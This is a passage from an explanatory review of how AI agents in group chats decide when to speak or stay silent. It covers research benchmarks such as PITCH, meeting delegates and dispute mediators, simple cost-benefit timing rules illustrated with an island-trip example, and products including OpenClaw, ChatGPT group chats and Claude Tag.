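| Facilitator messages per conversation | 5.31 | 4.00 |
| Friction and anger (1 to 5, participants' ratings) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort in speaking (1 to 5, participants' ratings) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Groups agreeing on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
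| Negotiations with a valid division of the money | 84.6% | 76.8% |

The facilitator spoke roughly a quarter less, and participants reported less friction. The drops in agreement could be due to chance, but they are large enough that the study can't rule out a real decline. The researchers also ran one study after the other instead of assigning groups to the two facilitators at random, and the second set of participants began with a lower opinion of AI facilitation. The ratings show how people felt about whole conversations, but they can't identify which messages should have gone unsent. Liu, Kuo and colleagues also note that their judge evaluates one decision at a time, so it can reward silence at every step without accounting for how a long silence affects the group.

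### Speaking for someone who is absent

An agent that represents an absent person can fail in the opposite way, by leaving that person's views unsaid. Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026) tested such delegates in *Speak for Me*, using 137 recorded design meetings from the AMI corpus. They used the first 60% of each meeting to prepare a profile of one participant and a briefing on points that person might raise. Then they replayed the rest with the delegate in the person's place. Each of the 1,126 test excerpts covers a moment when the real participant contributed an idea.

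The baseline was a prompted delegate adapted from *Meeting Delegate* (2025), an earlier study of the same task. Running on GPT-4o, it said nothing in 51.4% of the stretches. In one of them, somebody asked the group whether there were LEDs beneath the buttons of a remote control. The delegate, standing in for the interface designer, had a point about LEDs in its briefing but stayed silent on the grounds that nobody had cued the designer. Anyone can answer a question put to the whole group, but this delegate required something closer to an obligation to speak.

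Khan and colleagues' own system, CAPA, suggested putting the LEDs around or inside the buttons, which is what the real designer said next. It splits the work among several components, all using the same language model:

1. The perceiver keeps a structured record of the meeting: the current topic, decisions and open questions, each person's position, the points people have already made, and who has the floor.
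2. The predictor forecasts the next turn. The forecast plays no part in the decision to speak.
3. The controller chooses between silence and one specific point from the briefing. Helpers tell it which points are relevant, whether anyone has already made them, and who is best placed to speak.
4. If the choice is to speak, a generator puts the point into words in the absent person's style.
5. Once the meeting has moved on, two judges compare the forecast and the delegate's action with what actually happened. A bad forecast suggests that the record is wrong, and a recalibrator corrects it.

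Language models also judged whether the delegate had made the absent person's point, with a kappa of 0.71 against human annotators.

| Outcome of a test stretch | Prompted delegate | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Made the person's point in time | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke, but earned no credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Stayed silent throughout | 51.4% | 2.5% |

CAPA made the right point twice as often, but it also made uncredited contributions twice as often. Some of the uncredited contributions were close, such as a valid point from the briefing that wasn't the one the person had made.

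In Khan and colleagues' own test, the perceiver's record did less to overcome the silence than they claim. On 20 meetings, they removed the record and the recalibrator and gave the delegate a longer transcript instead. Silence rose from 2.1% to 10.9%, still far below 51.4%, so most of the improvement must come from the controller, its helpers and their instructions. The record mattered more for what the delegate said. Without it, the share of stretches in which the delegate made the person's point fell from 50.5% to 28.1%, and the delegate began repeating points that others had settled. Removing only the recalibrator, the predictor's only way to influence the delegate, lowered that share by about four points and didn't change when the delegate spoke.

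CAPA is also slow, so a meeting may have moved on before it reaches a decision. In a sample run with GPT-4o, a decision took about 11 seconds on average, not counting a pause built into the test software.

The larger problem is that the absent person had something to say in every test stretch, so a delegate that talked at every turn would have a silence rate of zero. In the sample run, CAPA spoke on 37 of 110 turns, or about 1.7 times per five-turn stretch on average, although each stretch tests for only one idea. Matched pairs like those in the Jarvis test would help here too. Khan and colleagues could add stretches in which a colleague has already made the absent person's point, and count how often the delegate repeats it.

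## Speaking now or waiting for a better moment

A message can be correct and useful and still come too early. Suppose Dana, Owen and Ruth are choosing between two weekends for their island trip, and Owen says he is looking forward to dinner there. Pip knows that the island's only restaurant stops taking weekend bookings at noon on Friday. That fact is relevant as soon as Owen mentions dinner, but the friends can't book a table until they choose a weekend, and Pip would be interrupting that choice. The same message would be very welcome once they have picked a weekend and moved on to meals, but useless after the Friday deadline.

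An agent that checks only whether its message fits the conversation would speak at Owen's first mention of dinner. To time its message better, it has to compare the present moment with the ones that might follow.

### What waiting is worth

The rule derived earlier from Horvitz compares speaking with saying nothing as if the agent could decide only once, but an agent that stays silent can usually speak later. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this the option value of waiting in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that offer unrequested help. Silence has no visible effect on the user, but it lets the agent learn more before it acts.

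The rule needs one more term. As before, $p$ is the probability that the message is wanted, $b$ its benefit and $c$ the cost of a needless interruption. Let $v$ be the expected value of speaking at a better moment, and $q$ the probability that such a moment arrives. If it never does, the agent stays silent and gains nothing. So it should speak now only if

$$pb-(1-p)c > qv.$$

When $q$ is zero, this is the earlier rule.

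Suppose the penalties are still $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, and Pip puts $p$ at 0.8 when Owen first mentions dinner. That is above the old threshold of 3/4, so under the old rule Pip would speak, for an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. If the friends later settle on a weekend and start discussing meals, $p$ might rise to 0.95, which gives $v$ = 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8. Waiting is then better whenever the chance of reaching that discussion before the deadline is more than 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The chance is surely that high on Monday, so Pip should wait, but by half past eleven on Friday it probably isn't, and Pip should speak at once.

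Delay can also make the message less useful. If the good tables are taken early and $b$ falls to 0.5 by the time the friends discuss meals, $v$ drops to 0.325. Pip should then wait only if the chance of that discussion is above 62%.

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013, dating from 1999) calculates how much value is lost by delaying an email alert. An email loses value at a rate that depends on its urgency, but the user will eventually open the inbox without an alert. An alert therefore saves only the value the email would lose before then, and the system should hold it back if the harm of interrupting the user outweighs that value. Similarly, somebody in a group may supply the fact unprompted, which is why Oh and colleagues made Jarvis wait for self-repair.

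To decide how long the scheduling assistant LookOut should wait before offering help, Horvitz measured how long people spent on an email before opening their calendar. This time increased with the length of the email, then levelled off. LookOut used a curve like this to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading.

An agent in a group chat can speak now or at many later moments. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for choosing when to decide, designed for systems that must classify a stream of measurements before it ends. At each step, the system estimates the total penalty for deciding now and for deciding at each later step, adding the expected penalty for a mistake to the penalty for delay. It decides now only if no later step has a lower estimated total. Otherwise it waits one step and estimates again.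 In tests on a large collection of real measurements, systems did significantly better when they could revoke a decision, as a car can release its brakes if the obstacle turns out to be a dark patch of road. A chat agent can't take back a message that people have already read, so it has more reason to wait.

### Asking the people who were in the chat

These rules all require some idea of when people would welcome a message. Transcripts don't record that, so Wang and colleagues asked the participants. Their benchmark, PITCH (Proactive Intervention Timing in Chat), is based on 35 unscripted typed chats among 89 people, in groups of two to four. The groups planned a trip or an event in 14 chats and discussed a research topic in the other 21. The chats lasted 15 to 25 minutes, with a median of 52 turns.

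Afterwards the participants reread their chat and, with help from a search tool and an AI model, wrote factual messages that an assistant could usefully have added. In a chat about a trip to Boston, for example, one message listed cheaper places to eat seafood. A language model then removed phrases such as "as Bob noted", which would have revealed where in the chat the writer wanted the message to go.

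For each of the 384 messages, group members marked an ideal turn, after which they would most like to see the message. They also marked an acceptable window, from the first turn at which it would be relevant to the last at which it would still be useful, or could say that it should not appear at all. They then looked at one another's choices and could revise their own. This produced 1,091 judgments, 384 from the members who wrote the messages and 707 from the other members.

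PITCH fixes the message in advance, which separates timing from content. It also collects judgments from the people concerned, which synthetic datasets such as When2Speak can't do. But it barely tests whether to speak at all. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments (4%) were outright rejections, because participants had written the messages to be helpful. A working agent would have to discard a much larger share of its ideas.

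### How far participants agree

Everyone in the group chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of the messages. For 54%, the choices were within two turns of each other, but for about 10%, the earliest and latest choices were at least 19 turns apart.

The windows overlapped much more. An individual window was typically six or seven turns wide (the paper gives both figures), and 77% of messages had at least one turn that every participant accepted. For those messages, the shared window was typically three turns wide.

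People tended to agree on where to put a message when it had an obvious place, such as after someone asked what the bus costs. They disagreed more when it could fit in two places. One group split over a suggestion about snacks, which fitted both when food first came up and when the topic returned much later. A comment about medical evaluation could either revive an earlier thread or support a claim made twenty turns later. Averaging the two positions would put the message somewhere nobody had chosen, so Wang and colleagues counted every participant's choice as valid.

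Some of the agreement came from the final stage, when participants saw each other's choices. A participant's ideal turn matched everyone else's 18% of the time before that and 29% afterwards. Agreement is also easier in small groups. The planning groups, typically of two people, were unanimous on 37% of messages, while the research groups, typically of three, were unanimous on 25%. All the chats were in English, among participants of roughly equal standing recruited largely through American universities and social networks. A team with its manager in the chat, or a family of eight, may well have different windows and fewer that everyone shares.

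### The same models with and without hindsight

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models under three conditions. Most models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 28 configurations. In the easiest condition, the model reads the full transcript and picks one turn for the message. In the live condition, the model sees the chat one turn at a time and answers "yes" or "no" after each turn to inserting the message there. The first "yes" is final. The third condition, five-turn lookahead, works like the live one except that the model may place the message after any of the five most recent turns, so it can see what followed a turn before choosing it.

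| Who placed the message | On someone's ideal turn | In someone's window | In everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, full transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, five-turn lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

(The last column covers only the 296 messages that had a shared window.)

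With the full transcript, the models did about as well as one participant guessing what the others would accept. When they had to decide live, they did far worse, and nearly all their errors were messages placed too early. They placed 46.4% of messages before anyone's window had opened and only 1.0% after every window had closed. On average, the models placed messages about a quarter of the way through the chat, while participants placed them about halfway through.

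The second column overstates the live results because a message counts as well placed if it suits any one participant, which a random turn does a quarter of the time. On average, a live placement fell within the windows of 34.5% of the group, compared with 76.1% for a placement by a group member.

Lay people recruited online, who had not taken part in the chats, also found the live task hard and placed 39.7% of messages too early. Wang and colleagues conclude that lay people do better than models, but the evidence is thin. Lay people hit an ideal turn 23.7% of the time, less than five points above the average for models. That difference could be due to chance, since it rests on either 192 or 331 placements (the paper gives both numbers). The researchers also excluded people who picked the first available turns regardless of the conversation, which lowers the human rate of early placements,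 but they did not apply this filter to the models. The best model configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, did better than the lay people, hitting an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, while the worst managed 6.2%.

A harder problem is that the participants knew how their chat had turned out when they chose the ideal turns. Someone who knows that the group will return to food at turn 40 can save the snack suggestion for then, but an agent at turn 12 cannot be sure that it will. So even an excellent live agent would fall short of the full-transcript score, by an unknown amount. The judgments also cannot show that a message would have improved the discussion, because a real message would have changed what people said next.

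### When the first "yes" is final

A model that sees the full transcript compares all the turns and picks the best one. In the live condition, besides not seeing later turns, the model has to make a separate decision after every turn, and a single wrong "yes" makes its final choice wrong.

An illustration shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a message's window opens after 25 turns, and on each earlier turn the model has a 2.5% chance of wrongly answering "yes", independently of the other turns. It is right on 97.5% of those turns, yet the chance that it places the message too early is

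$$1 - 0.975^{25} \approx 0.47.$$

Late errors are much rarer, because the model has to miss the whole window to make one. If the window is six turns wide and the model answers "yes" on each turn with probability one half, it misses the window less than 2% of the times it reaches it, or under 1% of all messages.

These numbers were chosen to resemble the PITCH results and are not estimates of any model's error rate. Real errors are also not independent, since a model that judges a message relevant on one turn will probably do so again on the next. Still, the example shows that a model could place nearly half its messages too early, and almost none too late, without a strong tendency to speak on any given turn. To keep early placements down to 10% over 25 turns, it would have to limit wrong "yes" answers to about one turn in 240.

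A deployed agent faces the same difficulty, because it can't unsend a message either. PITCH probably exaggerates the difficulty, though, because the model has the message from the first turn, long before the subject comes up, while a real agent would usually think of the message only after something in the chat prompted it. To separate the effect of the rule from the lack of foresight, researchers could have a model score each turn using only the conversation so far, then place the message at the highest-scoring turn after all the turns are scored. If that gave far better placements than the first "yes", the rule would be responsible for much of the gap.

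Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), in *Great! The Next Step Is*, found the same pattern in a different task. They used recordings of people following spoken instructions from a headset to do physical jobs such as mixing a drink. Every second, a model judged whether the person had finished the current step, and its first positive judgment would have triggered the next instruction. Given all the available context, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 81.6% of these judgments, but it would have moved on at the wrong moment in 35.7% of the 1,179 steps.

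The researchers also tried waiting for two or three "yes" answers in a row, which can reduce such errors but saves the person less time. In another version, the model estimated how many seconds the person still needed and checked again only after that time. With Gemini, wrong moves fell from 35.7% to 11.0%, but the share of possible time savings achieved also fell, from 44.9% to 31.9%. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, wrong moves became more common. Scheduling the next check seems to help only if the model can judge how long to wait.

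### Reasons for speaking

Wang and colleagues also looked at why models answered "yes", using another language model to sort 4,349 justifications from the live condition. Of these, 92.8% were based only on the message's relevance to the conversation at that point, and 7.0% on the moment itself being right. About six (0.14%) involved weighing whether to wait for a later moment.

This fits the idea that models judge whether a message is relevant when they should judge whether it is the right time to send it. But the sample contains only decisions to speak. A model that considered waiting and found it better would have answered "no", so its reasoning would not have been counted. The models were also asked whether to insert the message "now", but weren't told that they would be asked again after the next turn. A model could reasonably have taken "no" to mean that the group would never see the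 message. Wang and colleagues suggest testing other prompts. An obvious one would state that the model can wait and ask it to estimate the chance of a better moment.

### Building in the wait

In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) built a similar comparison into a system that warns when an online argument is about to turn into personal attacks. They first had nine volunteers read discussions one comment at a time and decide after each comment whether to raise the alarm. In their second round, the volunteers raised it in 15.6% of discussions that stayed civil, while the best existing model did so in 36.2%.

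Unlike the model, the volunteers tended to hold off when the tension was about to drop. They were not simply harder to alarm, since they raised the alarm at an average tension of 0.61, compared with 0.72 for the model, on the model's own scale from 0 to 1. Because of their caution, they raised the alarm in time for only 55.6% of the attacks.

To imitate this, Kim and colleagues added a step before each alarm. The system generates ten possible next comments and estimates the tension after each. If at least eight of the ten would bring the tension below the threshold, the system waits for the real next comment.

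| System | False alarms | Attacks caught in time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 34.3% | 76.1% | 70.9% |
| With simulated replies | 26.7% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| With a stricter threshold instead | 26.7% | 66.8% | 70.0% |

The last row is the most useful comparison. The researchers chose its threshold using the test answers, which a real system couldn't do, yet the system in that row still caught slightly fewer attacks than the simulations. So looking ahead helps, but most of the fall in false alarms could have come from ordinary caution.

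Pip could benefit from the same step before posting about the restaurant. It could generate several ways the chat might continue and check whether the friends turn to meals or somebody mentions booking. But Kim and colleagues simulated only one comment ahead, and the number of simulations grows exponentially with each further step. In PITCH, early placements came 15 turns before the ideal turn on average, which is much further ahead than such a system can simulate.

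How long to wait also depends on the kind of conversation. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mediators in simulated disputes. When the parties were competing or emotional, interventions worked best early, before positions hardened. In disputes with three parties or a long history, they worked better later, when a summary could bring together the points raised so far.

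Faster mediators did not always do better. Yun and colleagues scored eight mediators on how soon they stepped in after agreement dropped, with 100 for an immediate response. The two fastest, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B, both scored 84.6 but closed 19.9% and 15.7% of the gap that remained without a mediator, the smallest shares of the eight. GPT-5.4-mini scored 79.9 for speed and closed 34.4%. This doesn't prove that speed did harm, because the fast models may be worse mediators for other reasons, and a model that spoke at every opportunity would get a perfect speed score. Another limitation is that all the disputants were language models.

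### Posting late, beside the right turn

In typed chat, an agent can wait and then attach its message to the earlier turn it concerns, as a reply or in a thread. Wang and colleagues suggest this remedy, and their five-turn lookahead partly tests it, because the model could see how the conversation continued before placing its message at the earlier point where it belonged.

Allowing a delay of up to five turns raised the share of messages on an ideal turn only slightly, from 19.0% to 22.4%. A message that came 15 turns early would still be at least 10 turns early, and the first "yes" was still final. The score may also be too high, because a message inserted five turns back is counted as if it had been there all along. Nobody asked the participants whether they would have welcomed a message that turned up late in an old part of the chat.

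Even so, late replies change the cost rule, which assumed that an agent that misses its moment gains nothing. If Pip can still attach a useful reply afterwards, it loses less by missing the moment, and can wait until it is surer. A late reply under Owen's message about the nine o'clock boat would work well, as long as the friends haven't yet planned their Sunday around that boat. It works less well if everybody gets a notification, which interrupts the current discussion, or if nobody does and the reply goes unread. In a spoken meeting, the agent can't attach a reply to an earlier message, so it would have to bring the group back to the old topic aloud.

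An agent can also hold a message and keep reconsidering it. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a design in which planned messages sit on a timeline and the agent can revise, postpone or cancel them as events unfold, until they are posted and can't be taken back. Pip could schedule its note about the restaurant for Thursday evening, post it sooner if the friends start discussing meals, and delete it if Ruth says she has booked a table. If several drafts were waiting, Pip would also have to space them out. PITCH offers no guidance on spacing, because participants judged each message as if it were the only one the agent would send.

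## Group-chat products and what their users want

In the simplest group-chat products, people decide when the assistant speaks by mentioning it. In others, the assistant reads every message and decides when to reply. The companies behind them describe the intended behaviour in some detail, but publish very few figures on how often the assistant behaves as intended.

### Replying only when mentioned

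OpenClaw is a personal agent that works through its owner's accounts on WhatsApp, Slack and other services. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, a page of its documentation, the software by default handles a group message in four steps:

1. It checks whether the owner has allowed the agent to take part in that group. If not, it discards the message.
2. It looks for a mention of the agent. On services that support it, a reply to one of the agent's own messages also counts.
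3. If there is no mention, it stores the message as background and doesn't run the language model.
4. If there is one, the model reads the message along with the stored background and writes a reply.

This takes little compute, because a chat of 100 messages with four mentions needs only four runs of the model. It also produces very few unwanted messages, although people sometimes mention an agent without addressing it. Where a service has no formal @mentions, OpenClaw can search the text for the agent's name. That search would have triggered Pip when Ruth told Owen that Pip's packing list had saved her an hour.

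The main drawback is that people miss out on help they don't think to request. Owen won't ask Pip about the nine o'clock boat, because he believes it exists. Adapt, a company that sells an agent for Slack, reports that its customers and its own staff kept forgetting to tag the agent when it would have been most useful. Adapt was announcing a version that replies without a tag, so it had a reason to stress this problem, but the report is plausible.

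### Writing a reply that the software hides

An assistant that decides when to reply needs a way to stay silent. In PraisonAI, a toolkit for building chat bots, the model does this by returning a fixed string. The developer lets the bot receive every group message and turns on a silence option, which is off by default. The instructions tell the model when to answer and to return exactly NO_REPLY otherwise. After each run, the software checks whether the output matches a permitted string. If it does, the group sees nothing, not even a typing indicator. Otherwise, the software posts the output.

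The system withholds a message only if its entire text is NO_REPLY. An answer that mentions NO_REPLY therefore still reaches the group, but if the model adds an explanation to the string, the whole group will read both.

OpenClaw used to rely on the same string but has since reversed the default. In group chats, the model's output now stays private, and the model has to call a separate tool to send a message. A model that doesn't follow the procedure therefore stays silent, whereas under the old design it would have posted something. This failure is preferable if a needless interruption does more harm than a missed contribution.

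Silence is still a failure when somebody has asked a question. OpenClaw warns that some models write an answer but never call the tool that posts it, so the person who asked gets nothing. If the owner's settings block the tool, the software goes back to posting everything. The typing indicator appears before the agent has decided whether to speak, so the group may see Pip start typing and then post nothing.

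Both designs run the model on messages that need no reply. The table compares the costs for a chat in which the agent receives all 100 messages and is mentioned in four. In OpenClaw, this requires switching off the mention rule.

| Design | Runs of the main model | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mention-only | 4 | Silent when nobody thinks to ask |
| Small gate in front of the main model | As many as the gate lets through | The gate lacks the context to see a reason to speak |
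| Fixed string for silence | 100 | Posts a remark about staying silent |
| Separate tool for speaking | 100 | Writes an answer that nobody receives |

### ChatGPT in group chats

OpenAI began testing group chats in ChatGPT on 13 November 2025, in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later it announced that it would extend them to all logged-in users. One person could invite up to twenty others by link, and ChatGPT took part in the conversation. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company taught the assistant to follow the conversation and decide "when to respond and when to stay quiet". Users asked for a reply by mentioning ChatGPT. It could also react to a message with an emoji, which acknowledged the message without adding another one to read.

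People's messages to one another didn't count towards anyone's usage limit, but each reply from ChatGPT counted against the limit of the person it was answering. Taken literally, this rule means an unrequested reply could use up part of someone's allowance.

The announcement doesn't explain how ChatGPT decided when to speak, and it gives no error rates. OpenAI reported positive early feedback, but that could refer to any part of the feature. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted that most users at the time preferred to talk to AI one to one.

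The feature lasted less than eight months in its full form. From 9 July 2026, nobody could start or join a group chat, and the existing ones were to become read-only. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says the company made the change to keep the product simple and is still looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative. People may have had little use for a separate place to chat when their friends were already in another app, so the withdrawal doesn't show that ChatGPT spoke at the wrong times.

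### Claude in Slack

Anthropic put its assistant, Claude, into an app where teams already talk. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced the product on 23 June as a beta for business customers. It replaces an earlier Claude app for Slack. People can tag Claude to give it a task. If the customer enables "ambient" behaviour, Claude also flags information and follows up on unfinished threads without being asked.

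According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, whether Claude answers an untagged message depends on where someone posts it. Claude always answers direct messages. Once it has joined a thread, it replies there without another tag. In the main channel, it replies to some untagged messages, when it can answer a question or take on a task.

The thread rule is convenient for follow-up questions, but when two colleagues carry on talking below Claude's answer, Claude may reply to messages they meant for each other. Anthropic gives instructions for quieting Claude when this happens. Gumloop's Slack agent can reply to every message in a thread, but according to the company's *Why Does My Agent Respond to Every Message in a Slack Thread*, it automatically switches a busy thread to mention-only, based on how many people have posted there. It never switches back.

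Until August, Claude Tag used a gate of the kind described earlier, a small classifier that decided from each new message alone whether Claude should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) illustrates the weakness with two engineers investigating the same bug. Priya posts a theory, Devon posts evidence that bears on it, and neither asks for anything. The classifier does not prompt Claude to act on either message, although together they describe a useful piece of work.

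Anthropic removed the classifier on 13 August. Claude now uses the whole channel, its memory and any standing instructions to choose one of four moves:

- reply in the channel, if the answer is short, checkable and new to the group
- open a thread and start longer work there
- pass the message to work already under way
- say nothing

Like the threaded replies that Wang and colleagues suggested, the second move keeps a long answer out of the main conversation. Reading more context takes more computation, but Anthropic says it doesn't count the extra computation towards customers' usage limits.

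When Claude repeatedly finds nothing to add in a channel, it "goes to sleep" until somebody tags it. This saves computation and probably prevents some needless replies, but it also means that in groups that rarely need help, Claude responds only when tagged. If Pip worked this way, a few days of banter could put it to sleep before Owen mentioned the nine o'clock boat.

Anthropic says that Claude has become "roughly 30% better" at determining when to respond and when not to, but doesn't define the measure. The figure might mean that Claude makes 30% fewer wrong choices, for example on 7% of messages instead of 10%. It might also mean a higher score on the company's own rubric, whose criteria include how useful the comment is and whether a person would be better placed to answer. Without separate rates for false interruptions and missed interventions, a customer can't tell whether Claude has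 become better at judging when to speak or just speaks less often.

### What 28.8% more messages can show

*GCAgent* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large deployment at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, where users create agents with a chosen personality and voice and add them to their group chats. The system ran for over 350 days. In an A/B test, message volume was 28.80% higher in groups with agents than in groups without them, and the number of people reading messages was 11.07% higher.

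The only way to call an agent that Meng and colleagues describe is to tag it with "@", so people decided when agents spoke. The test compared having agents available with having none, and did not measure how well an agent would choose when to speak.

Message volume would be a poor measure of timing even for such an agent, because an agent that replied to every message would double a group's volume without anybody writing more. Meng and colleagues don't say whether their total includes the agents' own messages. If it does, about 14 tags and 14 replies for every 100 messages in an ordinary group would account for the whole increase, even if people said nothing more to one another. Higher readership is slightly better evidence, because it suggests that the agents weren't driving people away.

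We can also learn little from the deployment about assistants like Pip. Of more than a million agents that users created, 97% were for entertainment or companionship, and 65% of weekly active users were minors. Only two of the twenty most popular agents were practical helpers, a group secretary and one that answered questions. About 9% of their users came back the next day, compared with 25% for the entertainment agents. This doesn't necessarily mean the helpers were worse, since people who want company may have more reason to return the next day than people who want a train time.

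The number of messages in a group can even fall because an agent was helpful. If Pip corrects the ferry time at once, the friends avoid sending twenty confused messages on Sunday night. It would be more informative to give similar groups the same agent with different rules for speaking, then compare how often people ignored its messages, muted it or removed it.

### How much say people want

*Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies by IBM researchers on what control people want over an agent in group brainstorming. The agent, Koala, worked in Slack. *ChatMuse* (2026) describes the research as a comparison of proactive and reactive interventions. People in the first study liked having the agent in the group but disliked it when it seemed to dominate, and they wanted ways to control it. In the second study, the researchers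 gave group members working controls and asked what else they needed.

Houde and colleagues used both studies to list the choices a designer has to make: when the agent responds, what it contributes, where its messages appear, who can change its behaviour, and how. A single "proactivity" setting covers only when the agent responds.

The brainstorming setting probably made people more tolerant, because one more idea is often welcome there, even from someone nobody asked. *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent* (Muller, Houde and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same team, used a small sample of eighteen colleagues who already worked together.

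People also seem to like being asked first. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, tested a virtual co-host meant to make video meetings more inclusive, and participants preferred a version that asked before intervening over a fully autonomous one. This fits the preference for a raised hand in the Jarvis study. But participants also explained away the co-host's critical feedback. Groups that ignore one of their members may be the least willing to hear about it, so giving people control over the agent can make it less useful when its message is unwelcome.

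People also disagree about how much an agent should talk. Those who tried the inner-thoughts agent on Slack were divided over its most talkative setting. One participant told Liu and colleagues that it felt like chatting with a group of excited friends, but also that it spoke over people and brought up irrelevant topics.

Whether wrong interventions or missed ones matter more may depend on the agent's purpose. In *To Err is AI*, Do, Kong and colleagues (2023) studied a group-chat facilitator that made both kinds of error. They advise designers to choose between a cautious model and an eager one based on the effect they want. If an agent intervenes wrongly fairly often, they recommend that it repair the mistake in the conversation, which improved how people felt about the discussion. A repair adds another message to read, though, so it suits a facilitator better than an assistant that people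 hardly notice.

### In public or in private

The same team had earlier studied how an agent should address a group once it has decided to speak. *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 185 online workers formed 42 groups of three to six strangers. Each group had 30 minutes to agree on a slogan for a charity bake sale. Every six minutes, a simple program without a language model identified the person who had written the fewest messages or used the fewest different words, then sent a prompt.

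The program never had to decide whether to speak. Someone always ranks last, so it sent a prompt even when everyone was taking part. The experiment therefore tests only the form of the message. Seven groups received each kind of prompt, and the table shows five of the six kinds. Imbalance is a Gini coefficient, where 0 means equal contributions. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Form of the prompt | Imbalance | Effective | Intrusive | Embarrassing |
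|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the quiet person, in public | 0.19 | 4.44 | 3.75 | 3.91 |
| Names the quiet person, in private | 0.11 | 5.19 | 2.89 | 3.38 |
| Speaks to everyone, in public | 0.10 | 4.23 | 4.06 | 3.58 |
| Speaks to everyone, in private | 0.13 | 4.27 | 3.76 | 3.23 |
| General remark about balanced discussion | 0.15 | 4.32 | 4.34 | 4.12 |

Naming the quiet person in front of the others led to the least balanced discussions, although Do and colleagues had expected this approach to work through social pressure. Participants' comments suggest that some people answered once and then withdrew.

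The researchers conclude that a private message to the quiet person works best overall. The ratings support this more than the participation data do, because a public message to everyone balanced the discussion about as well (0.10 against 0.11). Across both wordings, people found private messages significantly less embarrassing than public ones. The evidence for a difference in intrusiveness was weaker. No type of message led to significantly better slogans.

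In the sixth condition, the program privately asked the most active member to bring the quiet one into the conversation. People rated this less intrusive (2.86) and less embarrassing (2.93) than a public prompt from the program, though it didn't produce significantly better balance. Some of the members it asked ignored the request because they were busy with the task. After the session, people in these groups said they were slightly more likely than before to draw in a quiet person themselves, while those who had seen the program do it in public said they were less likely to. The difference was only marginally significant, but it raises the possibility that people will, over time, stop looking after one another if an agent does it for them.

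### When members want different things

The conflict is clearest in participants' comments on the private prompts, which protect the quiet member but hide the agent's influence on the discussion from the rest of the group. Of those whose groups received private messages naming the quiet person, 24 valued being spared public embarrassment. But 12 said such messages were easy to ignore, 8 complained that the others couldn't see what the agent was doing, and 4 complained that the others couldn't help encourage the quiet person.

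Messages sent publicly to the whole group produced a different conflict. In the groups that received them, 22 people liked that nobody was singled out, and 17 disliked not knowing whom the message was for. Some active members thought the program was accusing them of slacking. Each count combines seven groups, so the counts don't show how often members of the same group disagreed. The best direct evidence of disagreement within a group comes from Wang and colleagues, whose participants often wanted the same message at different points in their own chat.

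*Group Conversational Agents* (Yeo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies and found similar recurring trade-offs between visibility and discretion, between an agent's initiative and the group's autonomy, and between the agent's authority and the group's ownership of its work. Most of the agents had a narrow role for a short time, so the review can't establish what people will want after a year with an agent in the family chat, when they may have stopped noticing it or lost patience with it. The review also covers much more than current assistants. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) points out that it includes rule-based agents and "Wizard-of-Oz" systems, in which a person secretly plays the machine, alongside agents built on language models.

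Private messages can resolve some of these conflicts. Leena AI's *Group Chat Agent for Slack* describes an assistant that replies either in the channel or in a private message, depending on the answer. A private message would suit a prompt to a quiet colleague, but it would work less well for the nine o'clock boat, because Dana and Ruth are planning around the same mistake. Pip could spare Owen some embarrassment by telling him privately and letting him correct the mistake himself, but then the others would depend on him to do so.

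Other conflicts are about who controls the settings. OpenClaw lets the agent's owner switch a WhatsApp group between mention-only and always-on, so the other members have to ask the owner to change it. Guru's *Tune how your Slack agent joins the conversation channel by channel* describes settings for each channel that regular users don't have to touch. An administrator controls how proactive Claude is in each channel, according to Anthropic's *Tasks to try with Claude Tag in your workspace*, but any member can tell it to reply only when tagged, and that instruction then applies to everyone in the channel.

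Anthropic's arrangement in effect lets any member stop Claude's unrequested replies. That protects whoever minds interruptions most, and the others can still tag Claude when they want something. But they lose the help they wouldn't have known to ask for. In the island chat, Ruth could silence Pip because she was tired of its seasickness remedies, and Owen would then miss the last ferry because Pip couldn't warn him.
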